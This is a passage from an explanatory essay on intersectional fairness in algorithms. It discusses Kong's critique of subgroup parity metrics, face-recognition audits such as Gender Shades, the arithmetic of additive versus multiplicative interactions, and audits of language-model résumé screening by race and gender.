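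Their last experiments examine the information lost by reporting a single number. Most intersectional metrics report only the largest gap between groups. If a program correctly identifies 10, 20 and 80 percent of the qualified people in three groups, the largest gap is 70 points. It is also 70 points if the figures are 10, 60 and 80 percent, although the middle group is much better off.

Wang and colleagues therefore ranked the four combinations of race and gender in the income data from 1 (best) to 4 (worst) by how well each program identified people with high incomes. They tracked the subgroups with the fewest and the most high earners, and averaged the ranks over five runs.

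| Method | Largest gap (points) | Rank of subgroup with fewest high earners | Rank of subgroup with most |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness correction | 13.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Reweighting the training data | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Changing the cost of errors | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Differential fairness penalty | 4.7 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| Combining several models | 18.2 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Kearns and colleagues' game | 6.7 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

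Four of the five algorithms greatly reduced the largest gap, but under every method the subgroup with the fewest high earners still ranked below the subgroup with the most. If many employers and lenders use programs with the same ranking, the same people lose a little each time, even though a gap of 3 points may seem harmless in one program.

The choice of measure can also change which algorithm appears fairest. In another test, combining race with disability, Kearns and colleagues' algorithm had the smallest gap, but reweighting did the most to weaken the link between a subgroup's income and its rank. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting both measures. They also point out that swapping the labels "Black women" and "white men" would not change the usual metrics, even though intersectionality is about the history that makes those groups different.

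## Does equality between subgroups capture what intersectionality means?

Most formulas for intersectional fairness compare subgroups with one another or with the whole population. In *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, the philosopher Kong (2022) argues that most of this work misunderstands both intersectionality and fairness. She uses "PA" (parity and attributes) for the view that a program is fair if some statistic is about equal across all combinations of protected attributes. She objects that PA tracks people's attributes but misses the oppression behind them, offers no good way to decide when to stop dividing people into groups, and wrongly equates fairness with equal distribution.

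### Attributes and oppression

Kong starts from the premise that intersectionality has always been mainly about how systems such as racism and sexism work together. Metrics of equality between subgroups use only labels such as "Black" and "woman", so she infers that a researcher could divide people into ever smaller subgroups and learn nothing about those systems.

Crenshaw's 1991 work on domestic violence gives an example of what comparing subgroups can miss. Many women of color could not leave violent partners because they were poor, had no child care or could not find work. Undocumented women feared that the police would deport them, and some shelters required residents to speak English. A shelter that counted its residents by race, income and language might notice that few immigrants came, but it would still have to look at its own rules to find out why.

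Kong reasons in the same way about face recognition software that makes most of its mistakes on Black women. The immediate cause is that the training data contain few photographs of them. Kong suggests that the workers who gather photographs may unconsciously think of white people and men as typical humans, and that teams of mostly white male engineers don't notice the result. She also cites interviews with data workers in Argentina and Venezuela, which point more to the workers' lack of power, since those who ignore a client's instructions risk losing access to the work.

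One can reply that a metric can be useful without containing the cause of a gap. The researchers who studied the health-care program first measured how sick Black and white patients with the same score were, then looked for the reason for the difference. Kong's own example begins with an error rate for Black women, which separate tests for race and gender could not have supplied. *Fairness with Overlapping Groups* (2020) proves, for a broad class of measures, that limiting unfairness at the intersections also limits it for each attribute alone, but the reverse does not hold.

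Finer measurement is therefore necessary even if it is insufficient, and Kong herself calls it a step forward. Her objection is stronger against researchers who stop at measurement than against measurement itself. Finding out whether most researchers stop there would require checking the literature.

### Power in thirty papers

Ovalle and colleagues looked for an answer by searching Google Scholar for "intersectionality machine learning". They found 75 relevant papers and kept the 30 published in AI conferences, journals and books. They checked each paper for six themes that Patricia Hill Collins and the sociologist Sirma Bilge consider central to intersectionality, using three or four questions per theme. A paper counted as touching a theme if it addressed at least one of that theme's questions, even implicitly.

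| Theme | One of the questions | Papers touching the theme |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Do the authors consider social categories that cut across one another? | 97% |
| Social justice | Do they say that social justice is their aim? | 83% |
| Social inequality | Do they acknowledge what their work implies for inequality? | 83% |
| Relationality | Do they discuss relationships between groups or structures? | 60% |
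| Social context | Do they name their own social context? | 57% |
| Power | Do they mention power? | 53% |

The figure for complexity is high partly because any paper that compares subgroups answers the question in the table. The figure for power is also inflated, since one mention is enough. Ovalle and colleagues complain that Foulds and colleagues refer to "interlocking systems of power and oppression" in their abstract but do not discuss power again. This is a little harsh, because the definition Foulds and colleagues propose does assume that systematic differences between groups result from oppression. The complaint fits other papers better. In one, researchers handled "intersectional fairness" by joining two columns of data, ethnicity and marital status, into a variable called EthnicMarital.

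Of the 30 papers, 22 cited scholarship on intersectionality from outside computer science. Of those 22, 14 (64 percent) discussed power, compared with 2 of the other 8 (25 percent). With so few papers, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten even if citing the scholarship made no difference. Researchers who already care about power are also more likely to read that scholarship, so reading it may not be why they discussed power.

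The coding also has limits. Three people read each of 11 papers and agreed on about 83 percent of their judgments, but some of the other 19 had only one reader. The review supports Kong's description of how computer scientists write about intersectionality. It can't show that their metrics fail, because a researcher can measure a real injustice without discussing power in the paper.

### Where to stop dividing people

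For her second objection, Kong imagines a company that trains a hiring program on 25 years of applications to predict which applicants will stay at least four years and be promoted at least once. The program favors white men over Asian women because the company rarely promoted the Asian women it employed. A team that accepts PA would equalize hiring rates by race and gender.

But suppose the program also prefers Asian men with work visas and East Coast degrees to Asian men with US citizenship and West Coast degrees, because of who happened to do well at the company. The team has to decide whether the second group needs protection too, and Kong argues that the team faces a dilemma.

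If the team protects every possible group, it will never finish dividing people into subgroups. Thirty yes-or-no attributes define more than a billion subgroups, so even a dataset containing everyone on Earth would have an average of only about eight people in each. Even a much shorter list is unwieldy. Himmelreich and colleagues get 2,592 subgroups by combining three yes-or-no attributes with three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities.

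The process ends with single individuals, and Kong doubts that giving every individual the same chance would specifically help women of color. Computer scientists have a different standard for individuals, called individual fairness, which requires a program to treat similar people similarly. However, *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2022) discusses the philosopher Will Fleisher's observation that a program can meet this standard by rejecting everyone. Somebody must also decide which applicants count as similar, and this again raises the question of which attributes matter.

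If the team protects only some groups, it has to choose which ones. Kearns and colleagues limited their method to large groups that a simple rule can describe. Kong calls this limit another form of gerrymandering, since oppression may be the reason a group is small in the data. Some groups do not appear in the data at all. Kong retells the experience of Sasha Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary design scholar, with airport body scanners. The operator has to press a button for "male" or "female", and Costanza-Chock's body sets off an alarm either way. No statistical test on the scanner's data could show that being nonbinary matters, because the system has no such category.

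A team could instead choose groups using evidence of disadvantage from outside its own dataset, such as employment records, complaints, interviews and earlier research. It would find a great deal about how employers treat Asian women and probably nothing about graduates of West Coast universities. Costanza-Chock's account is evidence of this kind, and it did not depend on anyone having recorded nonbinary passengers. Kong argues that the choice of relevant groups is always political and open to criticism. That is true, but a choice defended with evidence is not arbitrary just because someone can dispute it. A more serious weakness is that this approach will miss people whose treatment nobody has studied and who have had no chance to complain, so the team would have to keep its list of groups open to additions.

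### Intersectionality as a guiding ideal

The worry that groups will multiply endlessly predates fairness metrics. In *DeGraffenreid*, the trial judge feared that recognizing Black women as a protected class would lead to new classes governed by "the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". In *Intersectionality as a Regulative Ideal*, the philosophers Gasdaglis and Madva say they think the judge was wrong about Black women, but that endless groups are a real problem for anyone who treats intersectionality as a general theory.

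Suppose twelve Asian American women together sue their employer for racial and sexual harassment. If every social category changes the meaning of every other, the employer can argue that the women do not form a group, because the Vietnamese and Chinese women, the middle-class and working-class women, and the gay and straight women all suffered different wrongs. Gasdaglis and Madva add that the division continues even within an individual, because one woman's situation changes as she ages, loses a job or has a child.

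Gasdaglis and Madva's argument is also a problem for Kong, who blames the endless division into subgroups on PA's narrow focus on attributes. They show that talking about racism and sexism instead of race and sex does not end the regress, because oppression can be divided in the same way. What Black women suffer differs between rich and poor, and then again by religion or disability.

Gasdaglis and Madva's own solution is for researchers and activists to treat social categories *as if* they always affect one another, with the aim of revealing and resisting injustice. Evidence is still needed to show whether two categories do affect each other in a given case. The idea borrows from Immanuel Kant, who thought that scientists must look for unity in nature though they cannot know that nature is unified. Kant called a principle of this kind regulative, meaning that it guides a search without describing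 what the searcher will find.

Pay in the United States is one of their examples. The figures below are for 2013, as percentages of white men's earnings.

| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 75 | 67 |
| Women | 78 | 64 | 54 |

White women earned 22 percent less than white men, and Black men earned 25 percent less. If the two penalties added up, Black women would have earned 53 percent of what white men did, and if they multiplied, 59 percent. The actual figure was 64 percent, because the gap between men and women, measured against white men's earnings, was 22 percentage points among white people and 11 among Black people. These are raw averages that don't account for occupation, but they show an interaction between race and gender that could not be worked out from either alone.

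The sociologist David Pedulla found that race and sexual orientation interacted when he asked people to recommend starting salaries for invented job applicants. They suggested less for a straight Black man or a gay white man than for a straight white man, but not for a gay Black man. If disadvantages always accumulated, they would have suggested the lowest salary for the gay Black man.

On this view, a researcher never needs a full list of groups. The legal scholar Mari Matsuda calls the method "ask the other question". Someone who sees racism asks where the sexism is in it, and so on. A researcher who finds that sex made no difference in a particular case has still followed the ideal. This is a good answer to the charge that intersectionality is incoherent, but it helps an auditor less, because an audit has to cover a finite list of groups and the ideal sets no point at which the list is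 long enough. Two careful auditors could stop at different points and reach different verdicts on the same program.

### Equal rates and fair treatment

Kong's third objection is that equal rates can themselves be unfair. By one estimate from 2016, only about 40 Black women had ever earned a doctorate in philosophy in the United States. Suppose 30 white men and 3 Black women apply to a graduate program in philosophy, and an algorithm admits a third of each group, or ten white men and one Black woman. Kong argues that this outcome reproduces the situation that discouraged Black women from applying, and that a fair algorithm might admit two or all of the three Black women.

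If the program has only 11 places, admitting all three leaves 8 for the white men, whose rate falls from 33 to 27 percent. An opponent will say that the two men who lose their places did nothing to make philosophy unwelcoming. Freeman would have recognized this as the complaint of the "innocent", which he thought US law took too seriously. Arithmetic can't settle the disagreement, but adopting PA means favoring equal rates without defending that choice, and Kong is right that someone should have to argue for it.

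The example is a weaker objection to measuring fairness in general. Kong mostly discusses equal selection rates, and a metric that compares error rates would permit different selection rates. Himmelreich and colleagues' metrics require a program to work well enough for everyone, but they don't require equality. Admitting more Black women is also a way of distributing places, so this part of Kong's argument doesn't show that fairness involves more than distribution.

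Kong relies on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who defined justice as the elimination of structural oppression. Young thought that having an opportunity means living in conditions that enable a person to act, so she considered it a mistake to treat opportunity as something institutions hand out. In 2017, US mortgage lenders refused 18.4 percent of Black applicants and 8.8 percent of white applicants. Equalizing those rates would help people who apply, but it would leave in place the differences in wealth and credit history that Kong traces to slavery and segregation. Similarly, no admission rate at the philosophy program can change the fact that only three Black women applied, but mentors and courses on Black feminist thought might encourage more to apply.

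Kong therefore distinguishes a weak sense of fairness, which means removing bias from an algorithm after someone has found it, from a strong sense, which means using algorithms to challenge oppression and make society fairer. She asks what a program that predicts reoffending is for, and suggests that instead of deciding who goes to jail, it could help people escape the poverty, violence or addiction that could lead them to reoffend.

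Changing the purpose would change what the statistics mean. When a court uses the program to decide whom to jail, a false alarm jails an innocent person. If a city used the same scores to offer housing or drug treatment, a false alarm would give someone help they did not strictly need, and the serious mistake would be overlooking someone who needed it. An auditor who equalized false alarm rates without asking about the purpose might be correcting the wrong error.

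Kong expects some computer scientists to say that overcoming oppression is beyond their field. She agrees that it is not their job alone and recommends working with other disciplines and with the people an algorithm affects. Strong fairness also has no agreed test, which is a harder problem. A company can check whether it has equalized an error rate, but people who disagree about what a fairer society looks like will also disagree about whether an algorithm has contributed to one.

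### Ten desiderata and one hiring program

In *Toward Substantive Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness*, Mirsch, Wegner and colleagues (2025) try to turn criticisms like Kong's into guidance for developers. They list ten desiderata, which they describe as minimal requirements rather than a checklist that a team could complete.

*(Un)Fairness in AI*, Kong's post on the Blog of the APA, describes a company that hires 30 percent of applicants from each of eight groups defined by race, gender and disability. Suppose the team behind the company's hiring program achieves these rates, and the company hires 60 of 200 white men and 15 of 50 Asian women. Four years later, 40 of the men (67 percent) but only 3 of the women (20 percent) have stayed and been promoted. The team's test found nothing wrong because the hiring rates were equal. When the team retrains the program on the new records, it again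 learns to predict that Asian women will not succeed.

A team that followed the desiderata might proceed as follows.

| Desideratum | What the team would do |
|---|---|
| 1. Question the neutrality of the decision process | Ask whether past promotions measured ability or managers' preferences |
| 2. Make the developers' own standpoint explicit | Publish who defined "success" and what they assumed |
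| 3. Name oppression precisely | Write that managers' racism and sexism held back Asian women, if the evidence shows it, and not just that the data are "biased" |
| 4. Question the meaning of categories | Ask applicants how they describe themselves, and whether "Asian" hides important differences |
| 5. Do not rank oppressions | Interview people from groups too small for statistics instead of dropping them |
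| 6. Map structures of power | Find out who decides promotions, who controls the data and who can appeal |
| 7. Expect small changes to affect groups differently | Follow what happens to each group for years after a change in the cutoff |
| 8. Match the purpose to the context and the effects | Ask whether the company needs to reform promotions first, and whether it should use a program at all |
| 9. Examine privilege as well as disadvantage | Check whether white men's scores reflect better access to mentors |
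| 10. Use algorithms for change as well as criticizing them | Search the records for the points where Asian women's careers stall |

The first desideratum would probably help most here, because the program's definition of success causes the problem. Mirsch and colleagues add that an application may leave out relevant abilities. They suggest that dealing with racism or caring for others has taught some Black women to resolve conflicts, but that these women don't consider this a professional skill and employers don't ask about it. The seventh desideratum addresses a failure that has happened in practice. Mirsch and colleagues describe an evaluation of a labor market program that allocated its places fairly by the chosen criteria, although its model underestimated women's risk of long-term unemployment.

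Not all of this depends on intersectionality. Researchers questioned the health-care program's definition of need without using the theory, and a good engineer might question how "success" is defined for the same reason. The theory contributes more to the fifth and ninth desiderata, since a team concerned only with accuracy has little reason to interview people from tiny groups or to ask why white men do so well.

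Some of the desiderata are hard to combine with each other or with testing. If applicants describe themselves in their own words, as the fourth suggests, the team may have nearly as many categories as people, which is the same regress Kong describes. Interviews can show how a small group experiences the hiring process, but not whether the program rejects its members more often than others. Mirsch and colleagues accept that their proposals are often complex and costly to carry out, and call for feasibility studies and practical cases.

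## What do audits find where race and gender meet?

An audit is a structured test of how a system behaves, and most audits compare its results for different groups. The best-known audit of race and gender together, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested software that labels a face male or female. It covered products that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ were selling in the spring of 2017.

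### Three products and 1,270 politicians

The face collections researchers then used for testing contained few dark-skinned women. One that the US government had released two years earlier was 59 percent lighter-skinned men and 4 percent darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. All six parliaments had many women. The portraits were an easy test because most of the politicians faced the camera in good light.

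Buolamwini and Gebru recorded skin type instead of race, because racial categories differ between countries and people in one category can have very different skin. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-type scale that dermatologists developed to judge how skin reacts to the sun. A dermatologist assigned the final labels, and the researchers counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. The scale is coarse at the dark end, since three of its six types can describe people whom others see as white. The researchers labeled gender by name, title and appearance, and they recorded only two categories because the products offered only two.

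| Share misclassified | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |

Darker-skinned women were 21 percent of the politicians but accounted for at least 61 percent of each product's errors. If the companies had published only overall accuracy, Microsoft could have claimed 94 percent and IBM 88 percent.

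Nearly all the lighter-skinned politicians were European, and the European portraits tended to be sharper, so photo quality might have explained the software's results. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the 437 South Africans, whose portraits were consistent and of good quality. Microsoft's product misclassified 24 percent of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. There were only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so zero errors for them means little. But there were more than 150 darker-skinned women and more than 190 darker-skinned men, and photo quality is unlikely to explain the gap between those two groups.

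### After the companies changed their products

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. By then, all three original companies had released new versions.

| Darker-skinned women misclassified | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |
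| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |

Each product's overall error rate also fell, by 6 to 8 percentage points, so the companies did not make these gains by doing worse on other people. Public embarrassment is a plausible reason for the improvement, but the comparison with Amazon and Kairos can't confirm it, because nobody had tested their products in 2017 and they may have been improving too. The named companies could also have tuned their software to these particular faces, since anyone could reassemble the set from the published description.

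IBM reported that its new product misclassified only 3.5 percent of darker-skinned women in its own version of the test, compared with the 17 percent that Raji and Buolamwini found. IBM counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99 percent confident, whereas Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer. Excluding uncertain cases tends to remove more cases from the group that the software classifies least accurately.

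Labeling a face male or female is also a different task from identifying the person. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested how well 189 algorithms could tell whether two photographs showed the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, and they were often most common for African American women. A false match matters more than a wrong gender label when the police are looking for a suspect. Nobody can now repeat the original audit on all three products, because IBM left the face recognition market in 2020 and Microsoft withdrew its gender labels in 2022.

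### Adding and multiplying the gaps

Every product did worst on darker-skinned women, but this alone does not establish an interaction between skin color and gender. Darker-skinned women would also come last if having darker skin and being a woman were two separate disadvantages. To find an interaction, an auditor has to compare the results with what two separate disadvantages would produce, and there is more than one way to calculate that.

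Take IBM's product in 2017. Compared with lighter-skinned men, its error rate was 11.7 points higher for darker-skinned men and 6.8 points higher for lighter-skinned women. If the gaps simply add up, the rate for darker-skinned women should be

0.3 + 11.7 + 6.8 = 18.8 percent

The real rate was 34.7 percent, so the joint effect was 15.9 points larger than addition predicts.

Someone else might reason in ratios. Darker skin multiplied the error rate for men by 40 (from 0.3 to 12.0 percent), and being a woman multiplied it by about 24 among lighter-skinned people (from 0.3 to 7.1 percent). If the ratios multiply, the rate for darker-skinned women should be

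0.3 × 40 × 23.7 ≈ 284 percent

No error rate can exceed 100 percent. Taken literally, though, this rule predicts a figure far higher than the real one, which reverses the conclusion. An auditor could also multiply the ratios of *correct* answers, or use odds, as the most common statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes does.

| Rule for combining the two effects | Predicted error for darker-skinned women | The real 34.7% is |
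|---|---|---|
| Add the gaps in error rates | 18.8% | Larger |
| Multiply the ratios of error rates | 284% | Smaller |
| Multiply the ratios of correct answers | 18.0% | Larger |
| Multiply the odds of an error | 78% | Smaller |

All four rows are based on the same photographs and the same mistakes. The two ratio rules differ only in whether the auditor counts failures or successes.

Some of the disagreement comes from the tiny error rate for lighter-skinned men. There were about 385 of them, so 0.3 percent is one man. If IBM's product had misclassified ten, the ratio rule would have predicted 33 percent for darker-skinned women, slightly below the real figure, while the additive prediction would have fallen only from 18.8 to 16.5 percent. In the South African portraits, IBM's product made no mistakes on the few lighter-skinned women, so the ratio rule predicts an error rate of zero for darker-skinned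 women. The real rate was 33 percent. For Face++, the two rules give similar predictions, 5.9 percent by adding and 5.3 percent by multiplying, both far below the real 34.5 percent.

Better data would not fully solve the problem. Suppose the error rate is 10 percent for lighter-skinned men and 20 percent for both lighter-skinned women and darker-skinned men. The rate for darker-skinned women would be 30 percent if the effects of skin tone and gender add, and 40 percent if they multiply. No rate can match both, so whenever skin tone and gender each raise the error rate, an auditor will find an interaction on at least one of the two scales.

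The choice between adding gaps and comparing ratios should depend on what the auditor wants to know. Addition shows how many more people are affected. IBM's product misclassified 347 of every 1,000 darker-skinned women, about 159 more than the separate race and gender gaps would predict. Epidemiologists often prefer this scale when deciding whom to help. Ratios show whether being a woman raises the risk by the same factor regardless of skin color. Any report of "an interaction between race and gender" should name the scale, because readers need it to interpret the finding.

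### Résumés with different names

Audits of hiring software have produced a different ranking. Most adapt the name-swapping test, so they are open to the same dispute over whether a name isolates race. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, used 554 real résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. They put a name at the top of each résumé and had three language models turn every document into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for documents with similar meanings. They picked the 10 percent of résumés whose numbers were closest to those of each job description and checked whether each group appeared equally often. Each comparison involved 27 tests, one for each model in each occupation.

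| Comparison | Tests favoring the first group | Favoring the second | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men and Black men | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Black women and Black men | 18 | 4 | 5 |
| White women and Black women | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| White women and white men | 7 | 5 | 15 |

Black men did worst in the screening. White men had a statistically reliable advantage in 27 out of 27 tests, but that count doesn't measure how large the advantage was. With this many documents, even a small advantage can be reliable. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) reanalyzes the same data to describe how severe the consequences of such screening would be, which is closer to what an applicant would want to know.

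When Wilson and Caliskan compared all the men with all the women, 14 tests favored men and only 3 favored women. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where women did better than men of their own race more often than they did worse. The cutoff may explain the discrepancy, since the top tenth of a mixed pool contains different people from the top tenth of a pool of Black applicants. An auditor who didn't separate applicants by race would have concluded that the models mainly disadvantaged women.

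The finding about race also depends on which names the researchers chose. To imitate the American population, Wilson and Caliskan used white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black names. White names had the advantage in 23 of the 27 tests of race. When they chose Black and white names that were equally common, Black names had the advantage in 14 tests and white names in only 6. Although the first set of names is closer to what a real pile of applications would contain, the second comes closer to separating race from familiarity, and it suggests that much of the original gap was a preference for common names. Wilson and Caliskan repeated only the separate tests of race and gender with equally common names, so it remains unclear whether Black men would still have come last.

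A larger experiment asked chatbots to score applicants directly. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, published an early version, and the researchers summarized the full results in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). They generated about 361,000 résumés with random qualifications and names that suggested a race and gender, and had five models score them from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave these average scores, compared with those of equally qualified white men:

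| Group | Difference in score |
|---|---|
| Black women | +0.379 |
| White women | +0.223 |
| White men | 0 |
| Black men | −0.303 |

Black women scored highest of all, although adding the gap for white women to the gap for Black men predicts that they would score 0.08 points below white men. The example also comes close to fairness gerrymandering. With equal numbers of men and women, Black applicants as a whole scored only about 0.07 points below white applicants, because the advantage of Black women over white women offset most of the penalty for Black men. All five models favored women, and most penalized Black men.

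These differences are small on a scale of 100. If an employer used GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores to interview everyone who scored at least 80, about 35 percent of applicants, then for every thousand applicants in each group, 17 more Black women, 14 more white women and 14 fewer Black men would get interviews than white men. Even the gap between Black women and Black men would comfortably satisfy the four-fifths rule. Some people would still lose an interview, and an employer with thousands of applicants would repeat the effect in every round of hiring.

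### Newer models and conflicting results

The most recent audits mostly find small preferences for women and for applicants who are not white. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues found this pattern in several variations of their experiment in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025). In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), ten of thirteen models significantly favored women. The largest gap was 5.8 percentage points, in Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, an older model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini showed no measurable preference for either gender.

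GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only one of the thirteen models to favor men, by 1.9 points, and also the only one to favor white applicants. The gender result contradicts An and colleagues, who found that a model of the same name favored women. One team asked for a yes-or-no decision and the other for a score, and they used different résumés. A single audit is therefore weak evidence that a model is "biased against women", since another may find otherwise. The newer figures also report race and gender separately, so a model that seems to prefer Black applicants could still penalize Black men.

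A gap in scores between two names doesn't show whether the model raised one score or lowered the other. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) addresses this by including résumés with no name. One version of Gemini gave an underqualified applicant a lower score with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with none. A version of Claude gave a well-qualified applicant for a human resources job a higher score with either a man's or a woman's name than with none. An audit that compared only the named résumés could have missed both effects.

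Race and gender do not always interact. For *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), researchers told six language models to act as job seekers of a given race and gender and rate their interest in job advertisements from 1 to 10. When the advertisements contained coded exclusionary language, Black women gave an average of 6.80 and Black men 6.78, the lowest scores of any race. Gender made a difference of no more than 0.16 points within any race, and a statistical test found no evidence that race and gender interacted. Because the models rated advertisements as invented job seekers, the result is weak evidence of how they would judge a résumé.

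### Does disadvantage accumulate?

The group that fares worst differs between audits. Darker-skinned women came last in *Gender Shades*, but Black men came last in the two résumé audits that compared all four groups, and Black women came first in one of them. The résumé results don't fit the idea that each additional disadvantage makes a person worse off, which is what people often take intersectionality to mean. On that view, Black women should come last whenever racism and sexism are both at work.

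The résumé results count against Crenshaw's image of the basement, at least as a description of how software ranks people, because that image puts people with every disadvantage at the bottom. They fit her comparison with traffic much better, since she used it to argue that nobody could work out what happens to Black women by adding racism to sexism. Collins's account also allows for the results. Most people in her matrix are advantaged in some ways and disadvantaged in others, and being a man need not be an advantage for a Black man whom an employer imagines as a criminal. Wilson and Caliskan mention this stereotype, and An and colleagues suspect that the models have learned something like it.

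It is less certain whether the software is copying human employers. Wilson and Caliskan think it is, and cite a 2003 experiment in which the sociologist Devah Pager sent Black and white applicants to real employers. But all of Pager's applicants were men, so the experiment can't show that Black men do worse than Black women. An and colleagues think the models' biases differ markedly from those that earlier studies found in people. A high score from a chatbot would not show that Black women have an advantage in the labor market, where they earned much less than white men in 2013.

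Auditors need to test all four combinations of race and gender. An auditor who had read *Gender Shades* and checked only the results for Black women would have found no problem with GPT-3.5 Turbo and missed its lower scores for Black men.

### Separating two kinds of discrimination

Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, asked whether the metrics that computer scientists call intersectional can tell an interaction from two separate disadvantages. They define the interaction as

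I = P(Black women) − P(white women) − P(Black men) + P(white men)

where P is each group's chance of some outcome. This is the additive rule again, and for IBM's error rates it gives the same 15.9 points. In what they call multiple discrimination, race and gender each create a gap and I is zero. In intersectional discrimination I is not zero, but there is no overall gap by race or by gender. In compounded discrimination all three are present.

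They then invented five sets of 10,000 loan decisions. One had no discrimination, and the others had discrimination on one ground, on two separate grounds, through an interaction alone, or through both grounds and their interaction. Four metrics, including Kearns and colleagues' subgroup fairness, gave values near zero when there was no discrimination. All four gave higher values for two separate disadvantages than for the interaction alone, and the highest values when the two were combined. The values also rose steadily as the researchers strengthened either kind of discrimination. An auditor can therefore infer from a high value that subgroups are being treated differently, but not which kind of discrimination is responsible.

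One can see why without a simulation. Suppose three banks each have equal numbers of applicants from four groups.

| Approval rate | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank 1 | 60% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 0 |
| Bank 2 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% | −20 points |
| Bank 3 | 40% | 60% | 60% | 40% | −40 points |

The largest gap between subgroups is 20 points at every bank, and the largest ratio is 1.5, so a metric based on either would give every bank the same score. Banks 1 and 2 also have the same overall gaps, 10 points by race and 10 by gender. But Bank 1 penalizes being Black and being a woman separately, while Bank 2 penalizes only Black women. Kanubala and Valera are right that this difference matters, because a remedy for Bank 1 would have to help white women and Black men as well as Black women.

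Their definition of intersectional discrimination is harder to accept. When the groups are equal in size, it requires no average gap by race or gender, which is possible only if Black women do exactly as well as white men. Bank 3 meets this definition, but Bank 2, where only Black women suffer, counts as compounded, even though it is much closer to what most people would call intersectional. The simulation has the same problem. Its data for "interaction alone" applied the extra effect only to Black women, which also lowers the averages for women and for Black people.

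The evidence that metrics respond more to separate race and gender disadvantages than to an interaction between them is weaker than the evidence that metrics can't tell the two apart. The first finding depends on how strong the researchers made each kind of discrimination and how many people it affected. An interaction confined to Black women affects a quarter of the applicants, while separate penalties for race and gender affect three quarters. The simulation also added the penalties together before applying a cutoff, so they may not have added up in the approval rates, which Kanubala and Valera's definition is based on.

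They recommend causal methods that would separate the direct, indirect and joint effects of race and gender. Anyone using these methods would have to answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection that nobody can change one part of a social category while holding the rest constant. In the meantime, an auditor can report the four groups' rates alongside I, which takes one line of arithmetic to calculate.

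### From a gap to its cause

An audit can accurately measure how error rates vary by race and gender together without showing why. Buolamwini and Gebru warned that darker skin itself might not be the cause of the software's errors. Skin color correlates with face shape and with how men and women present themselves, such as hairstyle, and the training photographs may have included too few people with the face shapes or styles common among darker-skinned people. The companies had not said what photographs they used. IBM and Microsoft later credited better data for their improvements, but did not publish enough for outsiders to separate the effect of new photographs from that of other changes.

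Kong blames such errors partly on the makeup of engineering teams and adds that the industry has no jobs for people trained to notice racist and sexist stereotypes. The companies' workforces can hardly have changed much in the months before the second audit, so the companies evidently could fix most of the errors without changing who worked there. This doesn't refute Kong, since the same workforces had sold the earlier products without fixing the errors, or perhaps without checking for them. Interviews and internal test records could show which happened, but an audit of the software can't.

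The leading explanation for the résumé audits' results is the training that developers give a chatbot after it has learned from text, partly to reduce prejudice. Gaebler and colleagues suggest that this training causes the slight preference for women and for applicants who are not white, and An and colleagues suggest that it corrected some biases too far while introducing others. It would explain why so many companies' models favor the same groups. It might also help explain why Wilson and Caliskan's models mostly favored white and male names. Developers had given all three of those models extra training for tasks such as searching documents, though one model's training also covered generating text. But those models were also tested on a different task with different names. A better test would give the same résumés to one model before and after the later training, but outside auditors usually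 have access only to the finished model.

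## What does queer theory change in the study of gender and sexuality in computing?

Audits such as *Gender Shades* and the résumé tests can show that software works worse for some women than for others, but they rely on the assumptions that everyone is a man or a woman and that an observer can tell which. Queer theorists question both, and several researchers have studied what happens to people who don't fit them.

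### Two genders, fixed and visible

Automatic gender recognition is software that assigns a gender to a person based on their face, voice, name or other data. Its uses include targeted advertising and counting a shop's customers. Some ticket machines in Berlin used it in 2019 to give women a discount for International Women's Day, according to VentureBeat's *A transgender AI researcher's nightmare scenarios for facial recognition software*.

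*Fairness Through Feedback* (Quaresmini and Zanotti, 2025) describes how the software usually handles a photograph. It finds the face, crops the picture around it, and standardizes the size, angle and lighting. It then measures features, such as the positions of points on the eyes and jaw, compares them with patterns learned from labeled photographs, and returns "male" or "female".

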